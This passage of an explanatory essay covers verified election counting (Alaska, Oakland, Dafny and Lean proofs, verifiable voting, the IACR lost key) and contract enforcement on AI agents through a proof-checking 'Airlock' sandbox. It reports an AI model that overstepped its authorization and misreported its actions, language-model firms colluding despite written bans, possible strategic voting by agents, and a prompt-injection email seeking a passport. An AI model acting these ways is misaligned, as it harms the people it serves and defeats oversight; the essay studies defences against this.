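Overvotes cause a similar disagreement. Another voter in the same race ranked Begich first, both Bye and a write-in candidate second, Palin third and Peltola fourth. Under the statute, an overvote makes a ballot inactive when it occurs at the highest ranking for a candidate still in the race. Bye and the write-in were already out by the time Begich lost, so the statutory model skips the second ranking and counts the ballot for Palin. The published results fit a stricter rule that ignores a ballot's first overvote and every ranking below it.

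If Begich had been eliminated before Bye, the statutory model would also have made this ballot inactive, and it would have stayed inactive after Bye's elimination. A program that recalculated the inactive ballots each round would wrongly start counting it again. The implementation therefore has to carry a list of active ballots from one round to the next.

The state's counting software is proprietary, so Horowitz couldn't inspect it. She looked instead for rules that reproduced the published reports of all 22 contests that went past the first round. She started from the state's published settings and varied the remaining rules one at a time. Only one combination she tried matched every number in every report. An untested combination might match too, so the match is strong evidence of how the software behaves, but not proof.

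That combination ignores repeated marks when it checks for skipped rankings, as in the ballot for Begich and Palin, but keeps them when it checks for overvotes. If a voter marks Begich first and then both Begich and Palin second, the repeated mark for Begich creates an overvote, and Palin never gets the vote. Horowitz could not tell whether Alaska's election officials chose this or whether it is a side effect of the software.

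### How much the readings matter

About 35,000 ballot records contained a repeated candidate and about 9,500 contained an overvote. The two models counted only 75 records differently, in 10 contests, and in each case the statutory model counted a vote in some round where the other model did not. Repeated candidates caused 72 of these differences and overvotes caused 3. Both models produced the same winner and order of elimination in every contest. In the November 2022 House race, they differed on 14 ballots, of which the statutory model counted ten for Palin and four for Peltola. This reduced Peltola's margin from 24,792 votes to 24,786.

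The largest change in any margin was seven votes. That would rarely matter, but one seat in the state legislature was decided by exactly seven votes in 2022. None of the disputed ballots was in that contest. Alaska's courts have also said they prefer reasonable readings of election law that preserve votes. Part of the legal argument can be a theorem. Horowitz proved that, if the remaining candidates and the rule for overvotes stay the same, either always keeping repeated marks or always removing them would count every ballot that the software's apparent rule counts, and some others. Whether a court should therefore reject the apparent rule is a legal question that a proof in Lean can't settle.

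Elsewhere, the choice between such rules may have affected who won. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) describes a 2021 council race in Portland, Maine, in which the software reported that Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez had tied at 8,529 votes each. Under the rule used in Minneapolis, which skips an overvoted ranking and goes on to the next one, the same ballots would have given Mazer 8,552 votes and Rodriguez 8,539. Rodriguez took the seat after a hand recount. Both rules are reasonable, so the important thing is to choose one before anybody votes.

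### A wrong setting in Oakland

Unlike the law in Alaska, the rule in Oakland, California, was clear, but the software had the wrong setting. Three official candidates ran for a school board seat there in November 2022. If a voter left the first ranking blank, or gave it to a write-in candidate who was then eliminated, the voter's next-ranked candidate should have moved up. Instead, the software left these ballots out when it counted first choices for the official candidates.

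| | Correct first choices | Reported first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Hutchinson | 8,227 | 8,112 |
| Pecolia Manigo | 8,190 | 8,153 |
| Nick Resnick | 10,015 | 9,954 |

The reported totals put Hutchinson last, so the software eliminated him and Resnick beat Manigo. With the correct totals, Manigo is eliminated first and Hutchinson beats Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165. Resnick had already taken office when the county announced the error on 28 December. He resigned, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023. McCune calls it the first documented case in the United States of a processing error that led to the wrong winner being declared in a ranked-choice election.

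Horowitz argues that a checked proof of the result would have exposed the error before the county certified it. That is right if the specification states how to treat a blank first ranking. The proof has to cover the settings themselves, because the software did follow the setting it was given, and a proof of only that would not have exposed the error.

Even the correct count had odd features. Hutchinson beat Resnick head to head, Resnick beat Manigo, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322, so there was no Condorcet winner. Resnick could also have won with fewer first-choice votes. If 40 voters who ranked Resnick first and Manigo second had swapped the two, Manigo would have edged ahead of Hutchinson in the first round. Hutchinson would have been eliminated, and Resnick would have beaten Manigo. A verified program would reproduce all of this, because it is how instant-runoff voting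 works.

### Other ways to verify a count

Büttner, Dießl and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny*, present a library of four counting methods written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

- Score voting adds up the scores that voters give each candidate.
- The Borda count is the points system from the example of the three firms and their suppliers.
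- Instant-runoff voting works roughly as in Alaska.
- The single transferable vote extends it to elections for several seats.

Researchers proved that each program agrees with a mathematical description of its voting method, then generated ordinary code from the programs and used it in a voting website.

The single transferable vote sets a quota of votes for winning a seat. With 100 votes and three seats, the quota is 100/(3 + 1) + 1 = 26. A candidate with 40 first choices wins a seat with 14 votes to spare, so each of the 40 ballots passes to its next choice with a weight of 14/40 = 0.35. The researchers proved that the program fills the right number of seats, and that everyone who wins by quota had reached it when they won. If two candidates tie, the program picks the one listed first, so officials should shuffle the list of candidates before the count.

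The Dafny programs for ranked ballots require that no ballot name the same candidate twice. Somebody must therefore clean up the ballot with three marks for Begich before the programs can accept it, and Alaska's two readings differ on how to do that. The library's instant-runoff rule also differs from Alaska's on ties, because it eliminates everyone in last place at once. In the example with seven voters, it removes both B and C and always elects A, whereas either A or C can win under Alaska's rules. Both programs have valid proofs, so a contract that promised only "verified instant-runoff voting" would not determine the winner.

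Each count can produce its own evidence, as an alternative to proving the program correct in advance. Horowitz cites a 2015 paper by Dirk Pattinson and Carsten Schürmann in which the program outputs a certificate listing every step and the rule that justifies it. Anyone can check the certificate with a separate, simpler program. For Oakland, the certificate would start with the three correct totals, eliminate Manigo, transfer 4,194 of her ballots to Hutchinson and 2,150 to Resnick, and end with Hutchinson's victory. A certificate that started with 8,112 votes for Hutchinson would fail, because that number doesn't follow from the ballots and the rules. Voters would not need to trust the counting software or its settings, but they would still need a checker with the right rules.

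A second program can also catch errors without any formal proof. Horowitz notes that after Slovenia's 2022 parliamentary election, Bauer, Berčič and Zagorc independently recomputed the results and found errors in the official software that had initially caused the wrong candidates to be named as winners. This check takes little effort, and any country that publishes its ballots could arrange it, but it misses any mistake that both programs share.

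Holliday and colleagues instead used Lean to prove properties of a voting rule called Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest win in each cycle of head-to-head results. In Oakland, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 256 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 599 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48. Discarding Manigo's win leaves Hutchinson unbeaten, so he wins under this rule too. Such proofs help people choose a rule, but, as Büttner and colleagues point out, they don't come with a program that counts votes. Schulze devised another rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and it would also have elected Hutchinson. In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), he says that more than 200 organisations use it.

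### A correct count and a correct election

Horowitz's theorems begin with the state's electronic record of the ballots. By then, officials have decided who may vote, which ballots are valid and what each unclear mark means. If they made a mistake, or if a scanner misread the paper, the error carries through to the proven result.

A voter can also mark the wrong name. In November 2026, Alaska's ballot for the US Senate listed two candidates called Dan Sullivan, one of them the sitting senator. Mary Peltola won with a majority of first choices, so the ranked-choice rounds were not needed. NPR's *Mary Peltola flips Alaska's Senate seat into Democrats' column* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department had asked a judge to stop the state from certifying the result if the incumbent lost, so that the department could investigate whether the two names had confused voters. The judge dismissed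 the case, finding that such an order would "clearly violate" the right to a secret ballot, and the department plans to appeal. A verified count can't help with this dispute, because a ballot marked for the wrong Sullivan by mistake is still a valid vote for him. Only the rules on who may stand and how the ballot presents them can protect against such confusion.

Paper ballots let officials check the scanners. After Alaska's 2024 vote on whether to keep ranked-choice voting, officials scanned the ballots again, looked more closely at unclear marks, and hand-counted at least 5 per cent of the ballots in each state House district. KTOO's *The recount is over. Alaska will keep ranked choice voting* (2024) reports that the margin moved from 737 votes to 743. In a state House race, the margin moved from 12 votes to 9. These changes are about as large as those Horowitz found by changing the rules.

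A 5 per cent sample usually catches large errors but often misses small ones. If officials draw the ballots at random, the chance of missing all of k altered ballots is about 0.95ᵏ. For 100 altered ballots, that is 0.6 per cent. But switching four ballots from the winner to the runner-up can reverse a seven-vote margin. The sample would miss all four about 81 per cent of the time, so very close races need a full recount.

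### Letting voters check their own votes

Voting over the internet or on a touchscreen may leave no paper that the voter has seen. End-to-end verifiable voting is meant to supply other evidence. *vVote* (2014), which describes a system for the Australian state of Victoria, divides it into three parts:

- Cast as intended: voters get evidence that their ballot records the choice they made.
- Counted as cast: voters get evidence that the tally includes their ballot unaltered.
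- Universally verifiable tallying: anyone can check that the encrypted ballots produce the announced result.

For the first part, vVote lets sighted voters read their choices on a printed ballot. Some online systems instead let voters challenge the device that encrypts their ballot. After the device has encrypted a ballot, the voter can either cast it or make the device reveal how it encrypted the vote. A revealed ballot no longer counts, so the voter makes a new one. The device has to commit to the encryption before the voter chooses. If it alters ten votes and each voter challenges with probability one half, it escapes detection with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent.

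For the second part, the voter looks for the encrypted ballot on a public list. For the third, many systems use encryption that lets anyone add the encrypted votes into an encrypted total. Trustees then decrypt only the total and publish a proof that they did so correctly. Ranked ballots need a more complicated method, since a simple total doesn't contain enough information to transfer votes.

All this evidence must not reveal how anyone voted. Suppose Kim votes yes and Lars votes no in one election, and they swap votes in another, so the total is the same. The system keeps their votes secret if an outsider who sees everything it publishes can't tell the two elections apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Proofs about the tally can break secrecy, as *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) warns, so the definition has to cover them too.

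Publishing ranked ballots could also let vote buyers check how sellers voted. Alaska's House ballot in November 2022 had five rows and five columns of ovals, which allow 2²⁵, or more than 33 million, patterns of marks. A buyer could ask each seller to rank Begich first and add a unique pattern of stray marks further down, then look for that pattern in the published records. Yet Horowitz could not have recounted the elections without those records. Removing marks that can't affect the count before publishing the ballots would reduce the risk, but it would also hide the mistakes that revealed the difference between the two readings.

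### The election with a lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used Helios, an online voting system with encrypted ballots, for its 2025 election (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could read the tally and the association annulled the election. Heise's *WTF* explains that requiring all three parts was supposed to stop two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or decide the result, which the cryptographers apparently considered a greater danger than locking themselves out.

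Helios enforced the rule, so two trustees could not decrypt anything, even when everyone involved wanted them to. The rule was meant to protect the election, but it left the election without a result. Like the camera buyer's escrow, the election had a safety property but lacked a liveness property, in this case a guarantee that the result would become readable even if one trustee disappeared.

Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that any two of the three trustees are enough to decrypt the result of the rerun. To see how such a threshold can work, suppose the secret key is 7. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives the trustees the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the secret. One point alone doesn't reveal the secret, because a line through it can have any height at x = 0. Real systems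 use far larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, and the trustees can decrypt a result without putting the whole key together.

A lower threshold makes collusion easier, but adding trustees can reduce both risks. Suppose each trustee independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing a key and a 1 per cent chance of being willing to collude:

| Trustees needed | Chance of losing the result | Chance that enough trustees collude |
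|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five trustees is better than requiring two of three on both counts. The independence assumption is doubtful for collusion, since one trustee may persuade another, but the table still shows how much worse it was to require every trustee.

### Elections in which AI agents vote

Most evidence on AI voters comes from simulations, which mostly test whether voting helps a group of agents, not whether the election is secure. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), language-model agents shared a resource they could use up. Groups that elected a leader achieved 55 per cent higher welfare than leaderless groups and survived more than twice as long. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of electing a leader from the benefit of having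 one. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), agents represented communities in a city and voted on transit policies by approving exactly five proposals or ranking up to five. Nobody in those communities had told the agents how to vote, so "cast as intended" has no clear meaning there.

*AgentCity* (2026) proposes a legislature of AI agents whose decisions a blockchain would enforce. It cites a 2024 study in which rules that elect the Condorcet winner did better than plurality on accuracy, bringing out minority preferences and resisting corrupted agents. But the agents in that study voted sincerely and had nothing at stake, so the results may not carry over to agents that vote strategically or form blocs.

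The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that under any reasonable rule for choosing among three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misstating their preferences. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) proposes a test of whether models do this. The test gives a model its preferences, the voting rule and information about the election, then checks whether a different ballot would have produced a result the model preferred. It distinguishes models that vote honestly by choice from those that can't work out what the rule would do. The distinction matters for a contract because an agent that votes honestly only because it can't find a useful lie may start lying after its next upgrade.

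Minor clauses can also give one agent too much power. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), agents discuss a question and then choose an answer by simple, ranked, approval or cumulative voting. If a vote produces no decision, they discuss and vote again. If they run out of rounds, the first agent's answer wins. This rule is harmless if the agents only want the right answer, but if they have competing interests, the first agent gains by keeping the vote deadlocked. Choosing randomly among the tied answers would remove that incentive.

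In one respect, agents are easier to deal with than people. When officials find a confusing paper ballot, the voter has gone home, but a contract can answer an agent immediately:

```
A ballot is a list of candidates, best first.
It may leave candidates out, but it may not name anyone twice.
The contract rejects any other ballot and tells the agent why.
The agent may try again until voting closes, and its last accepted ballot counts.
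```

An agent that sent "Begich, Begich, Begich, Palin" would get the ballot back and could send "Begich, Palin" instead. Every ballot would then meet the requirements of the Dafny library, and nobody would have to interpret "disregard". The rule still needs a list of who may vote, since otherwise one principal could register a hundred agents.

Whether to keep ballots secret is a harder choice. A principal will often want to see how its agent voted, but a record that proves the vote to the principal would also prove it to anyone who had bought it. Open voting is probably better for many decisions among agents. For example, a marketplace of thirty firms choosing its escrow deadline could publish every ballot and let each firm recount them, unless the smaller firms are afraid to vote against their largest customer.

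## Making AI agents and people obey the contract

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model would push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and getting it to persist through obstacles.

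A principal who tells such an agent to spend at most 2,000 euros can't be sure that it will obey or report its spending accurately. The other party to a deal has even less assurance, because it doesn't choose the agent's instructions and usually can't see them.

### Stated rules and enforced rules

Written instructions sometimes work. In the catering experiments by Sajja and colleagues, telling agents not to be the first to break a contract made breaches much rarer. But a written ban did little to prevent collusion in an experiment in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of language-model agents ran competing firms that made the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not message each other, but they could collude by each leaving one product to the other.

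The experiment builds on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can each make two products. If the firms make a total of Q units of a product, its price is 100 − Q/2. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. If they compete on both products, each price settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only the product that it makes more cheaply, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Each firm therefore has an incentive of about 356 a round to collude.

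Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of the market. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned it. In the third, software monitored the firms' output and applied a published scale of penalties: a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit (at least 200 dollars), and finally suspension from the market. Firms could return to good standing by competing again. The software did not change the agents' choices, except to set a suspended firm's output to zero.

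The researchers ran each version 90 times, with pairs made up of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided up the products compared with a competitive market:

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
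| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the written ban (average grade 3.60) than without it (2.93). Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings.

The penalties worked partly by punishing firms that had already broken the rule. The software issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. The software also looked for some of the same patterns that the researchers used to grade collusion, so agents may have learned to avoid those patterns rather than to compete. Agents under penalties also received a status notice every round, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of these notices from the effect of the fines. Still, the difference between 44.4 and 5.6 per cent is large enough that a marketplace would be unwise to rely on a written ban alone.

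### Five means of enforcement

People who want a contract to bind can use courts, deposits, blockchain code, secure hardware or a proof for each action:

| Means | What it prevents | What it only punishes | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court remedies | Little directly, though fear of a judgment deters some breaches | Breaches that somebody can prove | The court, the evidence and the loser's ability to pay |
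| Deposits | Nothing directly, though fear of losing the money deters some breaches | Detected breaches, up to the size of the deposit | Whoever holds the money and whoever decides that a breach occurred |
| Blockchain code | Transfers on the ledger that the code forbids | Breaches elsewhere, if the code also holds a deposit | The code, the network that runs it and any oracle |
| Secure hardware | Tampering with the program that controls a device or account | Nothing by itself | The chip's maker, the program and the protection against physical attack |
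| A proof for each action | Actions through the gate that might break the constraint | Nothing by itself | The proof checker, the gate, the models of what actions do and the wording of the contract |

Courts can deal with breaches that nobody foresaw, which none of the automatic methods can do. They can also hold the people and companies behind an AI agent liable. But a lawsuit over the 20-dollar discount on computing delivered late would cost far more than 20 dollars, and agents might make thousands of such deals a day. Blockchain code is much faster than a court, but it controls only what is on the ledger.

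Secure hardware addresses a problem that a proof can't solve alone. If the seller runs the computer that checks the buyer's proofs, the buyer needs to know that the seller hasn't replaced the checker with a program that says yes to everything. Remote attestation provides evidence of this:

1. The operator publishes the program, and each party computes a fingerprint of it.
2. The buyer sends the computer a fresh random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old answer.
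3. The chip measures the program that it has loaded and signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The buyer checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

The parties then know which program is running, no matter who owns the computer, but not whether the program is correct, because the chip would also sign the fingerprint of a faulty program. The owner can still unplug the machine, and an attacker who extracted the chip's key could forge the evidence. These risks are probably acceptable for small purchases, but the parties to a large escrow should have a way to recover the money if the machine disappears.

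### The Airlock

Ciliberto and colleagues' framework, Proof-Carrying Contracts, combines attestation with a proof for each action. It runs the agent in a sandbox with no direct access to the outside world. The agent can pay, book or send documents only through the Airlock, a program that checks the agent's proofs and carries out approved actions. The Airlock also holds the passwords, payment credentials and escrowed money, so the agent can't use them on its own.

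A contract in this framework has the following main parts:

- The state is a description of everything relevant to the contract, such as the money committed so far, the bookings made and the time.
- The constraint, C, is a condition that the state must always satisfy while the contract is active. For a budget, it could be that commitments total at most 2,000 euros.
- The view is the part of the state that the agent can see. It might include the bookings but hide the contents of a passport.
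- Each tool has an input, a routine that performs the action, and a model of what may happen. The model, written D(i, s, s′), is true if a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through or end in state s′.
- The control step is a routine that only the Airlock can run. It starts the contract and looks after it between the agent's calls.

The contract also has a test for whether it is active, since the agent may act only between its start and its end.

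Suppose the agent asks to use a tool with input i after seeing view v. Its proof obligation is that, for every active state s that has the view v and satisfies C:

1. there is at least one state s′ for which D(i, s, s′) is true, and
2. every state s′ for which D(i, s, s′) is true satisfies C.

The agent must prove that, in every compliant state it can't rule out, the tool's model covers the call and everything the call may lead to satisfies the constraint. The Airlock writes this statement, so the agent can't submit a valid proof of something irrelevant.

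The first condition closes a loophole. Suppose a payment tool's model covers only payments in euros. A request to pay in dollars would have no possible results in the model, so "every result satisfies the constraint" would be true because there are no results to check. The first condition makes the Airlock refuse the call. A contract can also add preconditions through this condition, if its model covers a call only when certain facts hold.

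### A budget of 2,000 euros

Say the agent has committed 1,800 euros of its budget, and the payment provider may add a fee of up to 5 per cent. If s is the total committed before a payment of a euros, the model allows any total s′ that satisfies

s ≤ s′ ≤ s + 1.05a

The lower end covers the moment before the payment goes through. The agent must show that s + 1.05a ≤ 2,000 to satisfy the constraint in every case.

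If the agent tries to pay 195 euros, the total could reach 1,800 + 204.75 = 2,004.75 euros, so the obligation is false and the Airlock refuses the call. For a payment of 190 euros, the total is at most 1,800 + 199.50 = 1,999.50 euros, and the agent can prove that the payment is safe. The largest payment it could make is 190.47 euros.

The payment of 195 might have been fine, since a fee of 2 per cent would have brought the total to only 1,998.90. But the Airlock has to decide before anyone knows the fee. If the provider offered a binding quote of 2 per cent, and the tool's model took recorded quotes into account, the agent could ask for the quote first and then prove that 195 fits.

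Hidden information has a similar effect. Suppose the agent's view shows only that the total is from 1,700 to 1,800 euros. If the real total is 1,750, a payment of 195 is safe, but the agent can't prove that because it can't rule out a total of 1,800. Keeping more of the state private therefore makes the agent less able to act.

The payment routine should also record the maximum cost before it sends an instruction, and keep that record if the request times out, because the provider may charge the account as soon as it receives the instruction, even if its reply never arrives. If the agent tried to pay 190 euros and received no answer, the record would stand at 1,999.50 and the Airlock would refuse a second attempt. This prevents a double payment but blocks a retry when the first instruction was lost. To allow a retry, the parties need a way to confirm with the provider that it cancelled or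 never received the first instruction.

For a plain budget, a program that keeps a running total would do almost as well as a proof. Proofs are more useful when the parties can say what must never happen but can't easily list the safe actions. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A crash is fairly easy to define, but it is much harder to write rules that identify every situation in which braking or steering would lead to one.

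### What happens while the agent is thinking

The world keeps changing while the agent writes a proof, so the Airlock runs control steps continually. After each step, it reads the state and publishes a new numbered view. In a request, the agent names the view it relies on and the maximum number of control steps that may pass before the call runs. The proof must cover every active state that those steps could produce.

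Suppose a hotel's quote is valid for another 60 seconds and each control step takes at most 2 seconds. With an allowance of 20 steps, the call will start within 40 seconds, so the agent can prove that the quote will still be valid. With an allowance of 40 steps, up to 80 seconds could pass, and the proof would fail. A smaller allowance makes the proof easier, but the agent may have to start again if it runs out of steps.

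Between calls, the control step can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. For example, if the contract has a deadline, the control step must start the refund while there is still time. Before the contract starts, the parties check one proof that the control step keeps every compliant state within the constraint, so the agent doesn't have to prove anything about these steps.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent must book three nights and obtain a visa. It may commit 2,000 euros and send the family's passport only to the consulate. Every hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an expert both parties have accepted. The agency receives a separate 300 euros from escrow when the agent proves it has finished.

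The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded answer. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock refuses that too. Neither request has a valid proof, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the email or the agency's conflict of interest. The agent can collect the 300 euros without the family's approval once it has made the bookings and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

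This also protects the agency, because a family that was happy with the trip could not withhold the payment. The session is an illustration, not an experiment with a real agent.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that the constraint holds from the start of the contract until it closes, including while calls are running, for any sequence of requests and proofs. The argument is by induction, as it was for Ada and Ben's escrow. The control step starts the contract in a compliant state. Each later operation is either another control step, which the parties have already proved safe, or a call with a valid proof. So if the state complies before an operation, it complies throughout it, and the next operation also starts from a compliant state.

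Other theorems concern how the contract ends and whether its guarantees extend to the real world:

- A standard contract ends in at most one way. Either it never starts, or the Airlock settles it from a state in which the agent has achieved the goal, or the control step terminates it for an agreed reason.
- If a contract with a deadline starts, settlement or termination begins by that deadline.
- If the records describe the world correctly and the constraint captures the protection that the parties specified, that protection holds in the world too.

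These results depend on seven assumptions. Each could fail in the budget example:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent "prove" that 2,004.75 is less than 2,000 |
| The models include everything that can happen to the state | Somebody else can also spend from the budget during a call |
| The control step starts and keeps the contract within the constraint | The contract starts with 2,100 euros already committed |
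| The Airlock runs as specified | It checks a proof for 190 euros and then pays 195 |
| The records describe the world | The provider charges 6 per cent, so real spending is 2,001.40 euros while the record shows 1,999.50 |
| The constraint is enough for the intended protection | The constraint leaves out a tourist tax that the principal wanted to count |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent knows the card number and pays a shop directly |

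None of these assumptions concerns the agent's honesty or competence. The sandbox stops the agent from interfering while a tool runs, so engineers can study each tool without an agent present, and their conclusions apply to every agent. The parties would not need to repeat this analysis each time someone installed a new model.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published their definitions and proofs in Lean, so readers can use it to check that the theorems follow from the assumptions. Lean can't check whether a payment provider will keep its fees below 5 per cent. The researchers suggest that the parties write down who is responsible for each assumption like this, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. For example, the provider might accept responsibility for the fee limit, and the Airlock's operator for the sandbox.

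Some of this work can be reused. For example, a payment module could come with its own models and proofs, and a travel contract could combine it with a booking module. The proofs still apply if each module affects the other only in ways that the other's model allows. If the booking service could also charge the card directly, it would change the account in a way that the payment module's model doesn't allow, and somebody would have to revise the models.

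The theorems don't guarantee that the agent will get anything done. If the Airlock received no valid proofs, it would keep the family's money and passport safe until the deadline, but the family would have no holiday. The deadline theorem guarantees only that the refund will start, since the bank may fail to complete the transfer.

The family's privacy also depends on where the agent's model runs. If an outside company hosts the model, it receives what the agent sees, even though the Airlock checks every tool call. The contract has to either treat the company as a permitted recipient or require the model to run on protected hardware.

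### Can AI systems find the proofs?

For simple contracts, ordinary software can find the proofs without AI. In cents, the main part of the obligation for the 190-euro payment is:

```
example (fee : Nat) (h : fee ≤ 950) :
    180000 + 19000 + fee ≤ 200000 := by omega
```

The word "omega" calls a standard Lean procedure for this kind of arithmetic, which proves the statement in one step. The procedure fails for 195 euros because any fee above 5 euros would exceed the budget.

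Harder obligations might involve hidden information, many possible responses from a service or a long history of earlier actions. Tegmark and Omohundro cite AI systems that proved 56.5 per cent of theorems from Metamath in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. Those figures are old and come from mathematical theorems, not contract obligations. More recent work is encouraging. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a 2026 project in which a language model developed a substantial proof in Rocq that a compiler was correct, and Horowitz used language models for much of the proof work on Alaska's elections.

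Ciliberto and colleagues don't report how often agents find the proofs their framework needs, or how long the search takes. I suspect current models could handle most of the contracts people are likely to try first, since budgets, deadlines and lists of permitted recipients need only short proofs. I'm less sure they could find a difficult proof before a quote expired. No program can decide every statement expressible in Lean, so some safe actions will always lack a proof when the agent needs one.

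Such failures are safe but may be unfair. If two agents compete for the last hotel room, the one with the better prover may get it even if both offers comply with their contracts. The contract's authors can reduce this advantage by proving a general result in advance, for example that any payment a is safe if s + 1.05a ≤ 2,000. Each agent then only has to check that inequality.

A useful test would give agents realistic tasks and measure completed tasks, violations, refused calls and the resources used to find proofs. It would need all of these measures because a system that refused every action would have no violations.

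### Auctions and votes with many agents

The published framework covers one agent under one contract, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper. Extending the Airlock to an auction or a vote would be more complicated than adding agents to the sandbox.

Agents can make each other's proofs out of date. In the current design, a request has to rely on a view that the Airlock published after the most recent agent call. If ten agents prepare bids from the same view and the Airlock accepts one, the other nine have to submit their requests again. An agent could keep its rivals out just before the deadline by sending a rapid series of valid bids.

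The Airlock could instead let each proof allow for the other agents' possible moves, as it does for control steps. That would be easy in a sealed auction, where a bid's validity doesn't depend on the other bids. It would be harder if two agents shared the 2,000-euro budget. Each could prove from a total of 1,800 that a payment of 190 was safe, but the two payments together would bring the total to 2,180. The Airlock would have to run one payment, update the total and require a new proof for the other.

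Checking actions one at a time also can't enforce some of the most important properties of auctions and votes. The Airlock can protect a budget because each state is either within the budget or over it. Strategy-proofness depends on comparing what a bidder would get from two different bids, and ballot secrecy depends on comparing what an outsider would see under two different sets of votes. No single state can show whether either property holds, so the drafters have to prove them for the whole process in advance. The Airlock can then make sure every participant follows that process.

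The contract also needs a reliable way to finish. The travel agent has a good reason to prove it has finished, because it wants the 300 euros. In an auction, the losing agents gain nothing by proving who won, and a winner who regrets its bid might prefer the auction never to end. The control step should therefore close the bidding and calculate the result at the deadline, without waiting for an agent. In a vote, it should publish the result even if every agent on the losing side objects.

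Putting each agent in its own sandbox would not stop collusion either. As with the market stalls, bidders can agree on their bids before the auction, and the Airlock would accept those bids because they are valid, so the auction rule has to limit what colluding bidders can gain.

An Airlock could make collusion worse. The two firms in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had to trust each other to leave one product alone. If they could sign an enforceable contract to divide the market, neither would need to worry that the other might start competing. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring additional approval or disclosure for some contracts before an Airlock will run them. Somebody would still have to decide which contracts harm outsiders, and the firms would have a strong incentive to describe theirs as a way to cut costs.

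### Binding people

People can't be confined to a sandbox, so an Airlock can check only the actions they take through it, such as submitting a ballot or releasing money. It can't check what a seller puts in a box or whether two bidders have spoken on the phone. For these actions, the contract has to make a breach unprofitable.

Suppose a seller can gain 50 euros by breaking the contract, and the chance that somebody detects the breach is one half. If the contract takes a deposit of D euros from a seller whom it catches, the average result of cheating is

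50 − 0.5D

This is negative only if D is greater than 100. At exactly 100 euros, cheating and honesty are equally profitable, so the deposit should be somewhat larger, say 120. In general, if the gain is g and the chance of detection is p, the deposit must exceed g/p. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use essentially the same condition for fines. With the numbers from the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, collusion earns about 356 a round and the lowest fine is 35 per cent of 1,800, or 630. The expected loss from that fine exceeds the gain from one round of collusion if the chance of being fined is above about 56 per cent.

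The calculation assumes the seller keeps the 50 euros even when caught. If a refund from escrow or a court order takes back the gain as well, a cheating seller gains 50 euros half the time and loses D the other half, so any deposit above 50 euros is enough. The calculation also assumes the seller cares about average results. Someone desperate for 50 euros today may take the risk anyway.

Large deposits keep out people who can't afford them. If the chance of detection were only 10 per cent, the deposit would have to exceed 500 euros to deter someone from cheating to gain 50, which would exclude many small sellers. Reducing what a person can gain by cheating is often better. Suppose a translator could take 50 euros in advance and do no work. If the buyer instead pays in five instalments of 10 euros and checks the work before each new payment, the translator can gain only 10 euros at a time.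 With a detection chance of one half at each check, a deposit just above 20 euros is enough.

Deposits are useful for AI agents too, because the principal can provide the money. An agent may not care about losing 120 euros, but its principal probably does, which gives the principal a reason to choose a reliable agent and put it behind a gate. The deposit can also compensate the other side if the gate's assumptions fail, for instance if the payment provider charges more than it promised.

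Mistaken penalties make deposits less effective. Suppose the contract wrongly punishes an honest seller 2 per cent of the time. The threat then depends on the difference between the two chances, and the deposit must exceed

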